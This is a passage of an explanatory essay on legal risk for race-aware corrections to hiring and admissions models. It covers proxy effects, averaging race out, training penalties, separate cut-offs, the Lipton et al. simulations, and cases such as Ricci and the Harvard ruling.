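A developer without race data can rarely tell whether a model is using a proxy for race. The invented hiring company's auditor had to compare the two groups to discover that commute length was a proxy for group membership. But a company or college that acts on such a finding is taking race into account, and the Harvard ruling makes such decisions harder to defend.

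The legal risk depends largely on when the developer uses race data. A developer who only measures disparities doesn't need race data until the model has scored everyone, and can store it in a separate file. A developer who chooses among finished models based on their disparities also leaves race out of the models.

Changing the training label can also reduce a proxy effect. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, describes a health care model that chose patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. When researchers had the model predict chronic conditions instead, it remained about as accurate and the disparity shrank substantially.

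### Fitting with race, then averaging it out

Some economists and legal scholars propose a correction that uses race to find the weights but not to score anyone, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* explains. The developer first fits a model with race as a feature:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c × race,

where race is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The race term absorbs the penalty that past raters attached to the group, so the other features no longer have to carry it. When scoring new applicants, the developer replaces race with its average, r, which is group A's share of the data:

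score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c × r.

The last term is now the same for everyone and cannot affect the ranking.

In the earlier club example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B belonged to a club. Membership was worth 0.3 points of merit, and raters took a point off everyone in group A. The possible models compare as follows:

| | Weight on club membership | Group A's average score minus group B's |
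|---|---|---|
| True merit | +0.3 | +0.18 |
| Race used as a feature | +0.3, with −1 for group A | −0.82 |
| Race field deleted | −0.3 | −0.18 |
| Race fitted, then averaged out | +0.3 | +0.18 |

Averaging race out gives club members the credit they earned, unlike deleting the race field. But the corrected model does worse on an ordinary accuracy test. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in predicting the past ratings is 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the model with the field deleted, because those ratings include the raters' prejudice and the corrected model drops it.

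The method removes only one kind of bias. If teachers write colder letters for group A, the letters still lower group A's scores. If raters gave group B 0.3 points for club membership and group A nothing, the fitted weight would be 0.15, and group A would still get too little credit. The method also fails when other features identify race perfectly, because fitting can't separate their weights from the weight on race.

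In a more complex model, race can change the effect of other features. The developer then has to score each file once with each value of race and average the results. A college that only prompts a language model has no weights to refit. The nearest equivalent is Karvonen and Marks's method of neutralizing race inside a model, which does not require knowing any applicant's race.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a more basic objection. The method assumes that race exists separately from its proxies, but officials have often used those proxies to decide a person's race. Late nineteenth-century census takers classified people of mixed Native American and white descent as white if they lived among white people, and as Indian if they lived among Indians. Neighborhood helped define race in such cases, so no calculation could fully separate the two. The objection undermines any claim that the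 resulting model is perfectly race-neutral, but the method can still remove a penalty that raters attached to the recorded categories.

### Penalizing the disparity in training

A developer can also make the fitting process treat a gap between groups as a kind of error. Instead of minimizing prediction error alone, the software minimizes

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)².

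The developer chooses λ, which sets how much a gap counts. The software needs the race of people in the training data to calculate the gap, but the finished model does not need any applicant's race.

In the club example without a race field, setting λ to 1 raises the weight on membership from −0.3 to about −0.12, and a very large λ brings it to zero. No value of λ brings it to the correct +0.3, because the correct model leaves group A ahead by 0.18 points and the penalty applies to that lead too. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward equal outcomes, which is different from removing a proxy effect.

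A correction for a proxy effect can even create new proxies. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had cared only about experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring. When the researchers applied an existing correction of this general type, the model nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old practice would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

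Women's hair in the simulation was on average 9.7 units longer than men's, so a weighted sum could offset the six-year gap in experience by counting each unit of hair as about 0.6 years. A woman with 12 years of experience and hair of length 5 would then score 15, while a man with 6 years and hair of length 20 would score 18.

Employers are unlikely to measure hair, but other features can also stand in for gender. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a correction that favors applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, over applicants in machine learning. Although meant to help women, the correction would put a woman in machine learning at a disadvantage.

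Lipton and colleagues also tested the correction on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program. To simulate bias, they changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training the models. The other features revealed little about sex; given one man's file and one woman's, a model correctly identified which was which only 59% of the time. Even so, the correction turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose files resembled men's.

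If the features reveal race completely, a model without a race field can infer race from them and so reproduce any rule that uses race. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses race openly. Their argument fits Roberts's warning against doing indirectly what the law forbids doing directly.

### Separate cut-offs and the cost in accuracy

The most direct correction is to keep the model's scores but set a different cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if the estimated probabilities are right, this is the most accurate way to reach a chosen level of parity between groups.

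Suppose a model predicts success for anyone with at least a 50% chance of it. Accepting someone with a 48% chance lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.04, because the acceptance would be right 48% of the time and a rejection 52%. Accepting someone with a 30% chance lowers it by 0.40. Separate cut-offs for each group let the developer accept only the strongest rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group. A correction made without group data relies on guesses about who belongs to that group, so it passes over some of those applicants and accepts weaker ones.

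Lipton and colleagues compared the two approaches on public data. The ratio in the table is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 100% means the rates are equal.

| Prediction | Groups compared by | No correction: ratio (accuracy) | Correction blind to the group: ratio (accuracy) | Separate cut-offs at the blind correction's accuracy: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
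| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% (85%) | 29% (85%) | 52.9% |
| Bank customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% (89%) | 102% (89%) | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% (82%) | 85% (74%) | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% (87%) | 69% (86%) | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% (80%) | 84% (79%) | 100.2% |

The blind correction usually lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less. On the credit card data, it lowered accuracy by eight points and slightly worsened the disparity. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the method's approximations. For the master's program, it raised the ratio from 71.4% to 77.6% and could not raise it further. Separate cut-offs raised the ratio to nearly 100%, with accuracy less than one percent below that of the blind correction. None of these tests involved race, and each measured accuracy against past records that could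 be biased.

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) states the usual view that reducing a disparity often makes a model less accurate, but ignoring race can do so too. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) imagine a technology company where elective computer science courses predict job performance well for most applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants, who felt alienated in those classes and took fewer of them. A race-blind model gives the courses the same weight for everyone and misses strong minority candidates. A model with a separate weight for each group would be more accurate and select more of them, but it would score identical transcripts differently because of race.

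### Ricci and the timing of a correction

The Supreme Court considered a correction made too late in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. The ten candidates eligible for eight lieutenant positions were all white. Of the nine eligible for seven captain positions, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had passed sued.

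The Court ruled for the firefighters under Title VII. It held that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that its good intentions did not change this. An employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven lacked that basis because it could not show that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

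The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Kim therefore reads the case narrowly, as protecting candidates who had spent months studying for an announced exam. In her view, an employer can freely change a model for future applicants, who have no right to the old one.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) accepts that employers have this freedom when the new rule is race-neutral. For example, New Haven could have given the oral exam more weight for everyone if it had found at the design stage that this was equally valid and reduced the disparity. But Bent doubts that the Court's remarks cover a model that uses race in its calculations.

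The safest time for a college to compare models is before applications open. If it scored this year's applicants, saw the results by race and then replaced the model before sending offers, it would look much more like New Haven, because identifiable applicants would have lost places. The comparison would not be exact, since people don't usually study for a scoring model as the firefighters did for their exams.

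### Three views of race-aware corrections

Ho and Xiang see a serious risk that most fairness corrections violate the Equal Protection Clause. They compare separate cut-offs for each group to the 20 points that Michigan gave minority applicants, since lowering a group's cut-off by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to its scores. They also reject the defense that race is only one of many features in a model, because Michigan considered many other factors. They think using race only in training seems safer, but a court could still object if race motivated the correction or if proxies merely replaced race.

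The proposed defense comes from cases on government contracts, in which courts have allowed a government body to use explicit racial preferences to remedy its own past discrimination. The correction has to match the harm. For example, if a university could show that its own discrimination had lowered minority applicants' scores by an average of 20 points, it might be able to justify adding 20 points.

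Roberts's opinion in the Harvard case still recognizes a compelling interest in remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. Ho and Xiang suggest that a university might measure the harm done by its legacy preferences, but that example is harder to defend under this standard because legacy preferences are not generally illegal. Kim adds that few institutions will volunteer evidence of their own discrimination, because it would expose them to lawsuits.

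Kim argues that Ho and Xiang look for a special justification too early, because a court should first ask whether the developer discriminated at all. If supervisors consistently underrated Black employees who were just as productive as others, a developer who drops those ratings has removed an unfair advantage, and white applicants have no right to keep it. Kim cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a federal appeals court held that an employer did not discriminate by advertising a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. The extra competition hurt the plaintiff's chances, but the employer did not choose anyone by race.

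She thinks the law probably forbids corrections that force each group's share of good outcomes to match its share of the population. She is unsure whether penalties in training are legal, and argues that some models may lawfully use race even when scoring people, if race only changes how other features count and doesn't consistently favor one group.

Bent, by contrast, treats a race-aware constraint as disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it, because a person deliberately told the software to consider race. The main justification he proposes comes from the Supreme Court's *Weber* decision on voluntary affirmative action and a 1987 case that followed it. Those cases require that the employer address a clear imbalance in its workforce, not unnecessarily harm other workers, and not use the plan to maintain a racial balance permanently. Bent would relax the first condition so that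 an employer could act on evidence that an uncorrected model would probably cause a disparate impact.

Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race on "employment related tests." Congress added this rule in 1991 because officials had converted raw scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. A raw score of 300 could put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Bent argues that a model fitted to records other than test results is not a "test" under this rule. That argument would be weak for a model that mainly scores a skills exam.

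Bent and Kim also disagree about whether a rejected applicant could prove that a corrective constraint caused her rejection. Bent suggests that the applicant's expert could run the model again without the constraint, and that if the model then accepted her, the constraint was the cause. Kim answers that there is no single correct model to compare with, since even removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result.

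Each is right about a different kind of correction. Switching off a penalty or a separate cut-off leaves the rest of the process unchanged, so its effect is fairly easy to isolate. It is much harder to say what would have happened if a developer had chosen another label or data set at the start.

### What has changed since 2023

Kim predicted in 2022 that the Court would probably limit its decision to higher education and leave room for race-aware corrections. The opinion concerns admissions, but its reasoning about racial classifications has spread to other programs, as the earlier Small Business Administration example showed. Feingold's *Affirmative Action After SFFA* (2024) describes considerable confusion about what universities may still do to pursue diversity, even by race-neutral means.

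Black and colleagues argue that the ruling does not prevent companies from searching for less discriminatory models. They write that the Court objected to using race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, whereas a developer who compares models by their racial effects does not base any decision about an individual on race. They add that the civil rights statutes already require companies to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts. This second argument is now weaker for federally funded colleges and for lenders outside housing, because federal agencies have withdrawn many of their disparate-impact rules.

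*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) also supports Kim's approach, but for a different reason. It argues that correcting faulty measurement, or a model that predicts less accurately for one group, need not count as positive action (another term for affirmative action). The uncorrected model was never neutral, so correcting it does not necessarily give anyone a preference.

Yelnosky suggests that employers could still rely on the "manifest imbalance" doctrine from *Weber* after the Harvard ruling. The doctrine would help a private company defend a race-aware correction under Title VII, but a university's admissions office could not use it, because Title VI follows the constitutional standard.

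The recent rulings on selective high schools suggest that a court would also examine why a developer chose a corrected model, even if the model never uses anyone's race.

### From least to most exposed

The order below is a judgment about legal risk under the Constitution and Title VI.

| Correction | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring only | Nobody's score changes | The results may later serve as evidence of intent |
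| Choosing among equally good models before use | *Ricci* allows employers to consider fairness when designing a test | The developer chose the model for its racial effects |
| Fitting with race, then averaging it out | It aims to remove race's influence, whatever the resulting mix | Race data helped determine the weights |
| Penalizing disparity in training | The model doesn't use race to score applicants | It aims at a racial result and may use proxies to get there |
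| Using race as a feature or separate weights | It can be more accurate for every group | Identical files can get different scores because of race |
| Separate cut-offs | They preserve the ranking within each group | They work like Michigan's 20 points |

Using race data to measure a proxy effect is by far the safest option. Kim cites a case in which a federal court refused to apply strict scrutiny to the census's questions about race, because collecting information is different from using it to decide how to treat people.

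The legal case for the second correction is about as strong as for the third. Choosing among models has more support in the case law, but fitting with race and averaging it out has a more defensible purpose, because the developer does not aim at any particular outcome. Choosing among models would become the weaker option if a college tried dozens of models and kept the one that reproduced last year's racial mix, since Roberts condemned racial balancing. A developer who chose between two equally accurate models because one relied less on a proxy would have a much stronger case.

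A penalty in training is riskier because it builds a racial target into the calculation. Kim thinks developers can defend a correction more easily if they can give a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data. A penalty doesn't come with such reasons, but the developer can compare the model's weights before and after adding it. If the penalty has mainly reduced the weight on commute length, it may have removed a proxy. If it has increased the weight on an irrelevant feature such as hair length, it has created a new proxy.

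Even Kim expects most courts to be suspicious of the option at the other end of the table, separate cut-offs that aim at proportional results. Lipton and colleagues found this correction the most accurate for achieving parity, but that suspicion would make it the hardest for a college to defend.

The hiring company can avoid most of this risk. It can fit a test version of its model that includes group membership, see that the weight on commute length falls almost to zero, and remove that feature before the next round of applications. That result is a reason to drop the feature regardless of how dropping it affects the racial mix.
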